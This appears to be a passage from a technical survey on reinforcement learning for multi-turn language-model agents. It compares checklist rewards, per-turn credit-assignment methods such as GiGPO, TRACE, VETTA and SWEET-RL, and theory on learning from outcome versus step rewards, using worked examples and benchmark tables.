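Many agent tasks have no test suite, because a customer may want a clarifying question, a suggestion or a tactful refusal, which no program can check. *CM2* uses a checklist instead. For about $0.10 per conversation, GPT-5 reads a recording and writes yes-or-no questions for each exchange, meaning one user message and everything the agent does up to its reply. The weights of the questions in each exchange add up to 1. In one conversation, the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target, and one question, with a weight of 0.2, is whether the agent suggested a cheaper option instead of going on to write a caption.

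An item can depend on an earlier one, so that an agent gets credit for analysing search results only after obtaining them. During training, a language model with 3 billion active parameters answers the questions and also imitates the tools, since nobody has built working versions of all 5,000.

Under its instructions, GPT-5 should accept a different procedure if it produces the same verifiable result. But a sample item in those instructions requires the agent to call a particular tool with a particular value, so an agent that found the information another way would fail it. Some items are compulsory, and missing one ends the attempt because the next user message comes from the recording and may no longer make sense. A valid shortcut can therefore prevent the agent from reaching any later exchange.

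The formula for an attempt's score may rank a failed attempt above one that completes every exchange. It adds up the weights earned in each exchange and divides by the number of exchanges, which as printed seems to mean those in the attempt itself. Suppose the recording has four exchanges. One attempt earns 0.8 in the first exchange but misses a compulsory item, which ends the attempt with a score of 0.8. Another earns 1 in the first exchange and 0.7 in each of the other three, for a score of 3.1/4, or 0.775. Dividing by the recording's four exchanges would give the first attempt 0.2.

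The most useful experiment in *CM2* keeps the checklist fixed and changes how finely the algorithm distributes credit. The researchers compared three versions:

- one advantage for the whole attempt
- one for each exchange, compared with the same exchange in the other attempts
- one for each step.

Suppose 12 of 48 attempts satisfy an item. In the step version, each step taken while that item was still open receives +0.75 for it in those 12 attempts and −0.25 in the other 36. The algorithm then averages these values over all the items open at that step.

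The step version learned fastest at first but collapsed earliest. The version with one advantage per attempt started slowly but kept improving, so the researchers chose it. They summarised their approach as "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria". They attribute the step version's collapse to noise from the judge and the simulated tools. A wrong verdict on one item barely moves a score based on many items, but in the step version it directly changes the credit given to particular steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with a more accurate judge.

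With 48 attempts per conversation and one advantage for each, the 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Benchmark | After initial fine-tuning | After more fine-tuning on the RL conversations | After RL with checklists | The judge model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.59 | 18.36 | 26.76 | 32.03 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 19.37 | 26.75 | 36.50 | 34.25 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.00 | 13.50 | 27.50 | 20.50 |
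| ToolSandbox | 56.19 | 55.32 | 68.20 | 65.24 |

The trained model scored higher than its own judge on three of the four measures. A judge evidently doesn't have to be better at a task than the policy, perhaps because answering a specific question about a finished exchange is easier than conducting it. Further fine-tuning used the same conversations, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that the checklist reward improved the model more than imitation did. However, no run used a plain success score. The researchers also trained a reasoning model on 5,000 synthetic conversations that use τ²-Bench's retail and airline tools, and its score rose from 32.00 to 41.39. A check of the final database was probably possible there and would have made a valuable comparison.

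### Credit for each turn when the user's state is visible

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *EIBench* that per-turn credit can make a large difference. Their agents talk to a simulated user who may be distressed, angry about a mistake or pressing for something the agent should refuse. After each reply, the language model playing the user updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for how strong the user's negative emotion is and one for how good the relationship with the agent is. Each scenario defines a starting state, a realistic success and a clear failure. The outcome reward ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how far the final state has moved from the start towards failure or success.

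Because the outcome reward is already finely graded, the ablation mostly tests the effect of crediting individual turns. The scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a scale from −100 to 100, were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | −22.4 |
| final outcome only | −4.9 |
| final outcome plus each turn's change in the user's state | +10.0 |
| the same, with the attempt's average change subtracted | +22.4 |

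Suppose three turns change the user's state by 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10, where positive numbers are improvements. The average is 0.05, so the turns differ from it by 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05. The method multiplies these differences by 15 and adds the results, 0.75, −1.5 and 0.75, to the turns' advantages. These additions sum to zero, so they move credit from the bad turn to the good ones without raising the attempt's total advantage. If the method didn't subtract the average, each turn would get an extra 0.75 whether or not it helped.

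This seems to contradict *CM2*, where finer credit led to collapse, but the designs differ in two ways that may matter. In *EIBench*, the turn-by-turn changes add up to the final state, apart from limits at 0 and 100, so the two signals rarely conflict. A checklist judge scores each item separately and can be wrong about any of them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also keep the advantage for the whole attempt and only redistribute credit around it, whereas the finer versions in *CM2* replace it. Testing this subtraction with checklist rewards would show whether the second difference matters.

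The user's state is still only one language model's estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it also simulated the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Most of the training gain remained when the simulator changed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, training raised the model's score from −23.7 to +16.6.

### One agent, two reward functions

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, show what a designer might add when moving from single calls to whole conversations. They train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for users who change their minds, interrupt a task or leave out details. The first stage has 17,391 exercises that each ask for one response. The second has 5,639 conversations. Each stage has its own reward, where n is the number of calls the agent made and h is the number that match the reference:

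| What the reward scores | Single response | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| matching calls | 2h / (n + 1) | 2.5 × h/n |
| a clarifying question | −1 to 1, from a model judge | 0 to 1, from a model judge |
| going back to a value the user has replaced | – | −0.5 each time |
| inventing a value | – | −0.8 each time |
| calling a tool that isn't available | – | −1 each time |
| repeating the same call immediately | – | total reward set to −2 |
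| each distinct call after the first | – | +0.3, up to 0.9 |
| completing a chain of dependent calls | – | 1.0 for at least 50%, 2.5 for at least 80%, 4.0 for 100% |
| switching to the user's new request | – | up to 2.0, from a model judge |

Most of the additions concern behavior that cannot occur in a single response, such as returning to an outdated value or abandoning a chain halfway. The last two rows count at half weight, so the rewards for a chain are effectively 0.5, 1.25 and 2.0. As described, the program adds up all the parts over the whole conversation and limits the total to between −4 and 8, so the reward may still arrive as one score.

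The chain payments correct a weakness in the score for matching calls, which depends on precision and gives the agent no reason to continue. Suppose a chain has five calls and the agent has made the first four correctly:

| Next move | Without the chain payment | With the chain payment |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 3.4 | 4.65 |
| make the fifth call correctly | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| get the fifth call wrong | 2.9 | 4.15 |

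Without the chain reward, the agent gains nothing by finishing and risks losing half a point. With the reward, the last call is worth trying if the agent has more than a 40 per cent chance of getting it right.

As with other reference matches, an agent that achieves the same result with different tools earns nothing. A call matches if it has the right tool and argument names, even if the argument values are wrong. If the user has moved an alarm from 07:00 to 06:30 and the agent sets it for 07:00 again, the call still counts towards the chain, and the agent loses reward only through the separate penalty for outdated values.

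Zhu, Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn and averaged nine scores from three benchmarks:

| Reward | Average | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| without chain completion and switching | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| without clarification, call progress and penalties for loops and bad calls | 62.1 | 60.7 |
| without call matching and penalties for wrong values | 57.4 | 47.5 |
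| penalty for malformed responses only | 61.0 | 65.3 |

Three runs with the full reward averaged between 63.3 and 64.0, so the smaller differences may be noise. The loss from removing call matching is far too large to be noise. That version did worse than the one with almost no reward, possibly because the bonus for distinct calls doesn't require them to be correct.

Removing the rewards for chains and switching lowered the overall average by 1.7 points, mostly because of a drop on τ²-Bench. But the combined score for completing chains and switching tasks, which these rewards target directly, rose slightly, from 87.3 to 87.8 with familiar tools and from 81.2 to 82.1 with new ones. The rewards may have had so little effect because only 617 of the 5,639 training conversations contain a dependent chain, and the average conversation needs about two tools. In a chain of two calls, the agent can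 earn the reward for completing half the chain or all of it. The 80 per cent reward applies only when a chain has at least five calls.

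## Turning a final score into credit for each turn

Rewards for subgoals require someone to decide in advance what counts as progress. A designer can instead keep the final score and work out how much each turn contributed to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Each method needs something beyond the final score, such as a check on individual turns, states that recur across attempts, a known answer, or a second model that predicts success.

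### One wrong page in five turns

Suppose an agent has to find the year in which the architect of a town's old library died, and the correct answer is 1910. In attempt A, the agent

1. searches for the library
2. opens the library's page, which names the architect
3. opens the page of a painter with the same name
4. looks up the date of death on that page
5. answers with the painter's date.

In attempt B, the agent takes the same first two turns but opens the architect's page at turn 3 and answers correctly. In attempts C and D, it starts with the same search but opens a different library's page at turn 2 and fails.

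Only attempt B succeeds out of the four, so plain GRPO gives every turn of B an advantage of +1.73 and every turn of the other three attempts −0.58. In attempt A, the sound choice at turn 2 gets the same penalty as the mistake at turn 3.

The other attempts in the group partly offset this. The first search appears in all four, so its advantages add up to zero. Opening the library's page gets −0.58 in A and +1.73 in B, so the update still makes that step more likely overall. But if the agent in B had found the answer another way, such as from a list of local architects, opening the library's page would get only the −0.58 from A, and the update would make a good step less likely.

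### Why designers can't simply retry turn 3

The direct way to measure the effect of turn 3 is to return to that point, open a different page, let the agent continue and compare the results. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the choice's effect if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same rules for continuing and scoring. This method suits mathematical reasoning because the state is almost entirely the text so far, so a program can cut off a solution after any step and sample new endings.

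An agent's transcript leaves out much of the environment's state, so feeding it back to the model doesn't recreate the situation at an earlier turn. A website may have changed, a payment may have gone through, and a real user can't forget the last message. Intermediate actions are also harder to verify than lines of algebra. Each line of algebra can be checked against the one before it, but the value of a search may depend on pages that the agent hasn't opened yet. Of 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 include a way to handle weak checks on intermediate steps, and 19 include a way to handle limited replay of earlier turns.

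Records of past attempts can't always replace the experiment. In an example from the survey, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. The first action may be better on average, because the second would have failed wherever the agent took the first, or the reverse may be true. No method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can determine which.

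Zhang therefore warns that a score from a critic, judge or process reward model is only a proxy for a turn's causal contribution unless someone has calibrated it against real continuations or interventions. This warning applies to most of the methods below.

### Rewards attached to particular turns

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, train an agent to answer trivia questions with at most one Wikipedia search. Besides the 0.2 for a search that runs, the first turn earns 0.5 if the results contain the answer. A separate outcome reward covers the final answer and its layout. The program normalises the two rewards separately over the group, which gives a turn advantage Aᵀ and an outcome advantage Aᴼ, and then sets

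- first turn: Aᵀ + λAᴼ
- second turn: Aᴼ

The weight λ determines how much the final result counts at the first turn.

In the library task, suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for opening a page that names the architect, so A and B both receive it at turn 2. If the designer adds this reward to the final score, the four attempts score 1, 2, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives every turn of A an advantage of +0.30. Training would then make the wrong page at turn 3 more likely. With separate advantages and λ = 1, turn 2 of A gets an advantage of 1 − 0.58 = +0.42, while turn 3 stays at −0.58.

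The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with three versions of the reward:

| Training | Exact answers (%) | Searches that ran (%) | Searches that returned the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.7 | 28 | 19 |
| outcome reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both rewards added together | 33.5 | 100 | 74 |
| separate advantages for each turn | 50.1 | 100 | 79 |

The outcome-only run collapsed. The model stopped searching and mostly stopped following the required answer format, so this run is weak evidence about how to distribute credit. The last two rows are a more useful comparison. Both agents searched successfully every time, and their searches found the answer about equally often, so most of the improvement came from the second turn. When the program added the rewards together, a wrong answer that followed a good search received some of the search's credit, which probably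 explains the difference.

This method needs a program that can check individual turns, and Zeng and colleagues tested it on only two turns.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid checks on individual turns by comparing what happened after different actions in the same situation. Their method, GiGPO, searches a group of attempts for repeated environment states, such as the same web page. For each action taken from a repeated state, it calculates the discounted return

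Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each turn and γ is the discount factor. It normalises these returns among all the actions taken from that state, which gives a step advantage, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole attempt:

A = A(attempt) + ω × A(step)

The researchers set ω to 1. In the library task, all four attempts are in the same state at turns 1 and 2, but only A and B reach the library's page. The advantages are:

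| Turn | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. search for the library | −1.15 | +3.46 |
| 2. open the library's page | −1.15 | +3.46 |
| 3. open a person's page | −1.58 | +2.73 |
| 4. look up the date | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 5. answer | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The mistake at turn 3 now has the largest penalty in A. But the two sound turns before it also have larger penalties than under plain GRPO, because each action receives the return of its own attempt instead of the average return of every attempt that took the same action. The method still relies on B to offset the penalty on turn 2.

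A state can also recur within one attempt. In an example from WebShop, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back to the search results and clicks the right one. Both clicks lead to success, but the wrong one has a lower return because it comes more steps before the reward. A click on "next page" in a failed attempt has a return of zero, so it ranks last.

Training with GiGPO instead of GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8 to 86.1 per cent on ALFWorld and from 56.8 to 67.4 per cent on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 77.6 to 90.2 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 75.2 per cent on WebShop. These are averages over three seeds, for a version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The method needs no extra attempts or critic, and its calculations take about half a second of a six-minute update.

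GiGPO depends on states repeating exactly, as over 65 per cent did in ALFWorld. Its results on open-ended search are mixed. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO scored 27.7 per cent to GRPO's 30.0 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 33.0 to GRPO's 36.4 with a 30-billion-parameter model. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that GiGPO beat GRPO on the same benchmark, by 38.2 to 33.3, with a 32-billion-parameter model. But on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, it scored 13.3 to GRPO's 34.3 with a smaller model.

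A lack of repeated states can't explain a loss this large, because without them GiGPO reduces to GRPO, as Feng and colleagues point out. The discount may be responsible. If two attempts succeed from the same state, one after three more turns and the other after four, a discount of 0.95 gives them returns of 0.857 and 0.815. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so the update favours shorter attempts. In Yin and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus runs, the 8-billion-parameter GiGPO agent averaged 6.7 turns, against 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened a document that held the answer.

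### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE measures whether each turn made the correct answer easier to predict. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and, after every tool result, calculates the average log-probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the correct answer. The remaining gap d is the negative of this average plus a small constant, 0.1. A turn that changes the gap from d to d′ earns

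credit = log(d / d′)

A turn that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. The credits in an attempt add up to log(first gap / last gap), so an agent can't increase its total by repeating searches that add nothing.

Suppose the gap in attempt A is 4 at the start, 4 after the search, 2 after the library's page, and 4 after both the painter's page and the date lookup. The first four turns earn 0, +0.69, −0.69 and 0. The training program multiplies these credits by a weight and adds them to the attempt's usual advantage. With a weight of 0.2, the value listed in the paper's settings, turn 2 has an advantage of −0.44 and turn 3 has −0.72, so training still discourages the good turn, though less than the bad one. Turn 2 would need a weight above 0.83 to get a positive advantage. In the paper's test of different weights, 3 worked best, so the 0.2 and the 3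 are probably on different scales.

In the full method, each turn's credit is a weighted average over that turn and the next two, because a search may return only links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. The last few turns also receive part of the outcome advantage. In an attempt as short as A, this would affect turns 2 to 4 and blur the distinction between them, but in an attempt of forty tool calls it affects only the end.

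Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen models on synthetic search questions without first fine-tuning them on examples. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks.

| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
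| GSPO, a variant that applies the limit on policy change to whole sequences | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from rewarding correct answers, and the turn credit adds 4 to 6 points on average. The method is sensitive to its settings. In ablations run once each, too much weight on the turn credit lowered the smaller model's score from 35.6 to 31.1, and too long a look-ahead lowered it to 28.9, below plain GRPO.

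TRACE needs a short answer that the designer knows in advance, but it doesn't need repeated states or a way to restore them. Its measure of progress can credit an unhelpful turn or miss a useful one. A page that mentions 1910 for an unrelated reason may raise the answer's probability, while a search that rules out a tempting wrong candidate may not raise it. Tao and colleagues doubt that the measure suits long outputs such as a change to several program files, where many versions could be correct.

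### Predicting success with two value heads

A critic like PPO's doesn't need to know the answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, give one critic two outputs, or *heads*. One predicts the return before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. For turn k, with reward rₖ and predicted value Vₖ, the method calculates

δₖ = rₖ + γVₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

Aₖ = δₖ + γλAₖ₊₁

The first line measures how much the turn changed the prediction. The second passes part of any later surprise back to earlier turns, and here λ controls how much. Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.95 for turns. Suppose the critic makes these predictions in attempt A:

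| Turn | Predicted return before the turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. search for the library | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 2. open the library's page | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 3. open the painter's page | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4. look up the date | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5. answer | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Turn 3 gets the most blame, and later turns get almost none because the critic already predicted failure. Turn 2 has a negative advantage even though it doubled the predicted return. If λ were 0, its advantage would be +0.23, but the method would then depend entirely on the critic's predictions. A high λ relies more on what happened in the episode, but it also mixes in later mistakes.

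The token head distinguishes parts of a response. The method subtracts the response's average token advantage from each token's advantage, multiplies the difference by a weight α and adds the result to the turn's advantage. Suppose turn 3 has an advantage of −0.50, its tokens average −0.3, and the token that picks the wrong page has −0.8. That token is 0.50 below the average, so when α is 1 it gets −0.50 − 0.50 = −1.00. The differences within a response add up to zero, so the token head can't change the average credit for the turn.

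The success rates below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and for a 3-billion-parameter vision model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Turn-PPO uses a critic only for whole turns.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 | 60.9 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 40.2 | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| Turn-PPO | 94.3 | 50.7 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
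| VETTA | 95.5 | 52.2 | 84.9 | 80.7 |

Turn-PPO already achieves most of the gain over GRPO, so the turn-level critic seems to matter more than the token head. On Sokoban, GRPO benefited greatly from denser rewards, whereas the two methods with critics did about as well without them. This suggests a good critic can replace some hand-written rewards. On WebShop, VETTA led GiGPO by 6.4 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but by less than a point with the larger one.

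The rule for combining the two advantages also affects the score. On WebShop, the smaller model reached 72.8 per cent with VETTA's rule, but 55.0 per cent when the program added the full token advantage without subtracting its average. It reached 68.0 per cent when the critic and the policy were trained on turns alone. Most of the reported variation comes from sampling one trained model several times, not from repeating the training, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

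VETTA needs only rewards from the environment, but it also needs a critic. Chen and colleagues built the critic from only the first two of the model's 28 layers, which cut its computing time by about 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop. The small critic also led to higher success than the full one. On longer tasks, an accurate critic may be harder to train.

### A critic with access to the solution

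During training, the designer often has information that the agent will not have once deployed, such as a reference solution. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to the critic. In the paper's main task, the agent receives a vague description of a Python function and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds before writing it. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the attempt succeeded. The critic sees the reference code, so it can judge whether a question concerns a detail that matters.

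The critic is a language model trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. For each turn, it calculates an advantage, the average over the turn's tokens of

log(probability under the critic / probability under a frozen copy of its starting model)

It then estimates the probability that the first attempt is the better one as

σ(β × (sum of the first attempt's advantages − sum of the second's))

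where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and β is a scaling constant. Training makes this probability high for the attempt that really was better.

The formula compares only the totals, but the pairs can still show which turn mattered. Attempts A and B in the library task have the same first two turns, so the advantages of those turns cancel out when the totals are compared. The critic can account for the different results only by scoring turns 3 to 5 differently. If two attempts differ from the first turn, the pair doesn't narrow down which turn mattered, and the critic has to generalise from other pairs.

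In the second stage, the agent generates 16 candidate replies for each turn of the recorded conversations, and the critic ranks them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the agent on pairs of one reply from the better half and one from the worse half, making the better reply more likely relative to the other. This stage needs no new conversations, which helps when each one takes a person's time.

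An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved these shares of the programming tasks:

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 22.4 |
| imitation of successful attempts | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL without averaging over a turn's tokens | 3.6 |

SWEET-RL beat DPO applied to whole attempts only when its critic had the reference code and enough training data. With 3,000 training samples, it did worse. Without the averaging over tokens, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter. The SWEET-RL paper compares only methods that learn from recorded conversations, so it has no results for GRPO or PPO.

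They also tested the critic by using its scores to choose replies, which is closer to the calibration Zhang asks for than measuring prediction accuracy. At each turn, an untrained agent wrote several replies, and the environment carried out the one the critic ranked highest. This improved success more than ranking the replies with a critic that lacked the code, a critic that predicted the success rate, or a general model acting as judge, which tended to rank long or well-formatted replies higher.

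The hidden information may also mislead the critic. If the reference function rounds its result down, the critic may rate the agent higher for happening to assume rounding down than for asking about rounding. But the agent can't know the right assumption without asking, so asking is the better habit for new tasks.

### Asking the agent which turns mattered

Self-Credit uses the agent's own account of its attempt. When the transcript becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the turns containing important evidence, and it cites turns again at the end. Credit based on citations alone would be easy to exploit, since an agent could cite everything. Yin and colleagues therefore match similar turns across the group and multiply each cited turn's advantage by a weight:

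| Which attempts cite the turn | Weight in a success | Weight in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| at least two successes and no failures | highest | – |
| both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| at least two failures and no successes | – | at least 1 |
| one attempt only | above 1 | 1 |

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1, except that summaries and final answers in successful attempts automatically count as cited.

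These weights can't reverse the sign of an advantage, so the good turn 2 in attempt A would still get at least the full penalty of −0.58. The rule could even increase that penalty if two failed attempts cited the library's page and the only success came by another route, because it would then treat opening the page as a repeated failure.

The method still did well on BrowseComp-Plus, with 83 test questions and three seeds. It scored 47.0 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 40.6 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 33.3 and 27.7 per cent, but it ran without summaries to manage long transcripts. SUPO, a fairer baseline that uses summaries and gives every turn the same credit, scored 36.9 and 32.1 per cent.

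Without the penalty for repeated failures, the scores fell to 34.9 and 26.5, below SUPO's, and the smaller model searched excessively without settling on an answer. Limiting the rule to cited turns also helped, as the scores were 42.2 and 27.7 when it applied to every turn. The method needs a way to recognise similar actions, which is easier for searches that return overlapping documents than for edits to a program. It also needs both successes and failures in the group.

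### When step scores conflict with the final result

A designer who doesn't trust step scores enough to train on them can still use them to find better attempts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, trained a model to give each step a score so that the scores add up to the attempt's final reward. When they trained a WebShop agent on these scores alone, its average step score kept rising, while its success rate rose at first and then fell. Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, therefore repeats a cycle:

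1. It trains a copy of the agent on the step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts tasks, and the program stores these attempts with their final rewards in place of the step scores.
3. The original agent trains on final rewards for three updates, with seven eighths of the data from its own attempts and one eighth from the best stored ones.

In the library task, a copy trained on useful step scores might open the architect's page more often and produce more attempts like B. If the scores wrongly favoured the painter's page, the resulting attempts would get a final reward of 0, and the program would rarely select them. The step scores influence which attempts the agent learns from but don't change those attempts' final rewards.

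With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method improved success as follows:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, before and after (%) | WebShop, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 → 74.7 | 65.1 → 70.6 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 → 90.4 | 67.4 → 75.3 |
| PPO | 68.0 → 76.6 | 57.3 → 69.3 |

The gains with a 7-billion-parameter model were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model already finds a wider range of successful attempts.

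Training the copy takes extra computation that the baselines didn't use. The best control for this trains the copy on final rewards instead of step scores. With GRPO on WebShop, it reached 64.1 per cent, no better than GRPO alone. The step scores therefore seem to account for the rise to 70.6 per cent, although results varied by four to five points between seeds. The choice of stored attempts mattered far more. When the program selected them at random, most were failures, and success fell to 12.8 per cent.

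## When a final outcome carries enough information

Suppose an agent handles each turn correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the task requires every turn to be right. It then completes about 12 per cent of 20-turn attempts (0.9²⁰) and 0.5 per cent of 50-turn attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 50 turns, about 96 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so a final reward of 0 or 1 produces no update from those groups. A more reliable agent meets the same problem on longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99 per cent reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

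This arithmetic only concerns how often the agent succeeds. When a group contains both successes and failures, the final reward must also provide enough information to identify which turns made the difference. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on whether it can.

### Errors the agent can repair

The calculation above treats the first error as fatal, but agents often notice a mistake and fix it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors in OSWorld's desktop tasks (54.8 per cent) and from 66 of 201 errors in web tasks (32.8 per cent). If an agent makes an error in a fraction e of its turns and repairs a share f of those errors, its chance of finishing T turns with nothing left unrepaired is

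(1 − e × (1 − f))ᵀ

This assumes that errors are independent and repairs take no extra turns. With e = 0.1, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 turns | Success over 50 turns | Groups of eight with no success at 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 32.8%, as in the web tasks | 25% | 3% | 78% |
| 54.8%, as in OSWorld | 40% | 10% | 43% |
| 90% | 82% | 61% | under 0.1% |

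Agents usually repair their errors quickly. In *When to Intervene?*, they typically recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median recovery took two steps.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4's edits in SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. The first failure may have made the next edit harder, or some edits may have been hard from the start.

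Uneven difficulty can raise the overall success rate. If an agent's per-turn reliability is 99 per cent on half the tasks and 81 per cent on the other half, the average is still 90 per cent, but about 30 per cent of 50-turn attempts succeed. Almost all those successes come from the easier half, so the agent learns almost nothing about the harder tasks from the final reward.

Recovering from a mistake also depends on feedback. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that correct their reasoning using only their own judgement do not reliably become more accurate, and can become less accurate. An error message or a failed test gives the agent outside evidence that something went wrong. The environments with the most turns therefore often help the agent recover the most.

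An agent can also catch errors before acting by sampling several possible next steps and taking the majority choice. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, calculates how long a chain of steps can be when each sample has a 5 per cent chance of error and the whole chain may fail at most 10 per cent of the time. The limit is 2 steps with one sample per step, about 13 with three samples, and about 80 with five. These figures assume that the samples err independently, which is optimistic for samples from one model.

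### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two datasets of the same recorded attempts, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the total reward for each attempt. They prove that learning from the totals requires no more data than learning from the step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the situations a new policy would reach.

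Their coverage condition compares how often two policies take the same action in the same state. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. The coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value of d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a), over all steps, states and actions

If the new policy opens a certain page in 10 per cent of attempts and the recorded policy opened it in 2 per cent, the ratio for that action is 5. A small C means the data contain reasonably many examples of everything the new policy does.

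The condition can hold even if the data contain no complete trajectories like those of the new policy. Suppose a task has 50 turns with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. If the recorded policy chooses at random and the new one always picks the better option, C is 2. The corresponding ratio for complete trajectories is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Before this result, researchers usually worried that learning from total rewards would depend on the ratio for complete trajectories.

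The conversion from totals to step rewards works as follows:

1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a function that gives each step a reward, choosing it so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the known total.
3. Use this function to label every step in the second half, then run any offline learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

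The fitted rewards may differ from the true ones even if they match all the totals. For example, a function could give every first step 0.1 too much and every second step 0.1 too little. Errors that cancel in the recorded attempts may not cancel in those of a new policy, which might combine the beginning of one attempt with the ending of another.

Shared states limit this danger. Suppose two different searches lead to the same page, and the agent can continue from there in two ways. If the data contain all four combinations and the fitted rewards match all four totals, both searches must have the same error before the page, and both endings must have an error after it that is equal and opposite to that one. The errors therefore cancel in any new combination too. Jia and colleagues extend this argument to approximate matches and many steps. States where the errors don't reliably cancel must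 be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often.

For H steps and n recorded attempts, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The true reward function must be among the candidates. To keep the same guarantee when a task grows from 10 to 50 steps, with C unchanged, the number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 125. This is an upper limit, and real data may be kinder, but "polynomial" can still mean expensive.

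Guo's thesis tries to measure the remaining gap for a related problem, learning to verify a chain of reasoning. Guo estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n / ln n for a chain of n steps, or roughly 6.7 at 20 steps. On the MATH problems, where chains average 14.3 steps, the formula predicts a factor of 5.4, and the measured factor was 4.8. The measurement is better evidence than the formula, because the two bounds in Guo's theorem, as printed, grow with chain length in the same way and so don't imply the ratio. A factor of five is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem but would still matter to anyone paying for the data.

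### When the agent collects its own data

Jia and colleagues' conversion applies to existing data, but an agent in training generates new attempts as its policy changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case. The number of attempts its algorithm needs is proportional to H³/ε² times a measure of how varied the reachable states and actions are, where H is the number of steps per attempt and ε is the permitted loss. A comparable method with step rewards needs only about H times fewer attempts.

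The algorithm estimates step rewards and future success jointly, and revises both as data arrive. The researchers show that an agent that fits a reward model first and then explores with it may never collect the data that would correct the model, and that in the worst case no number of attempts is enough.

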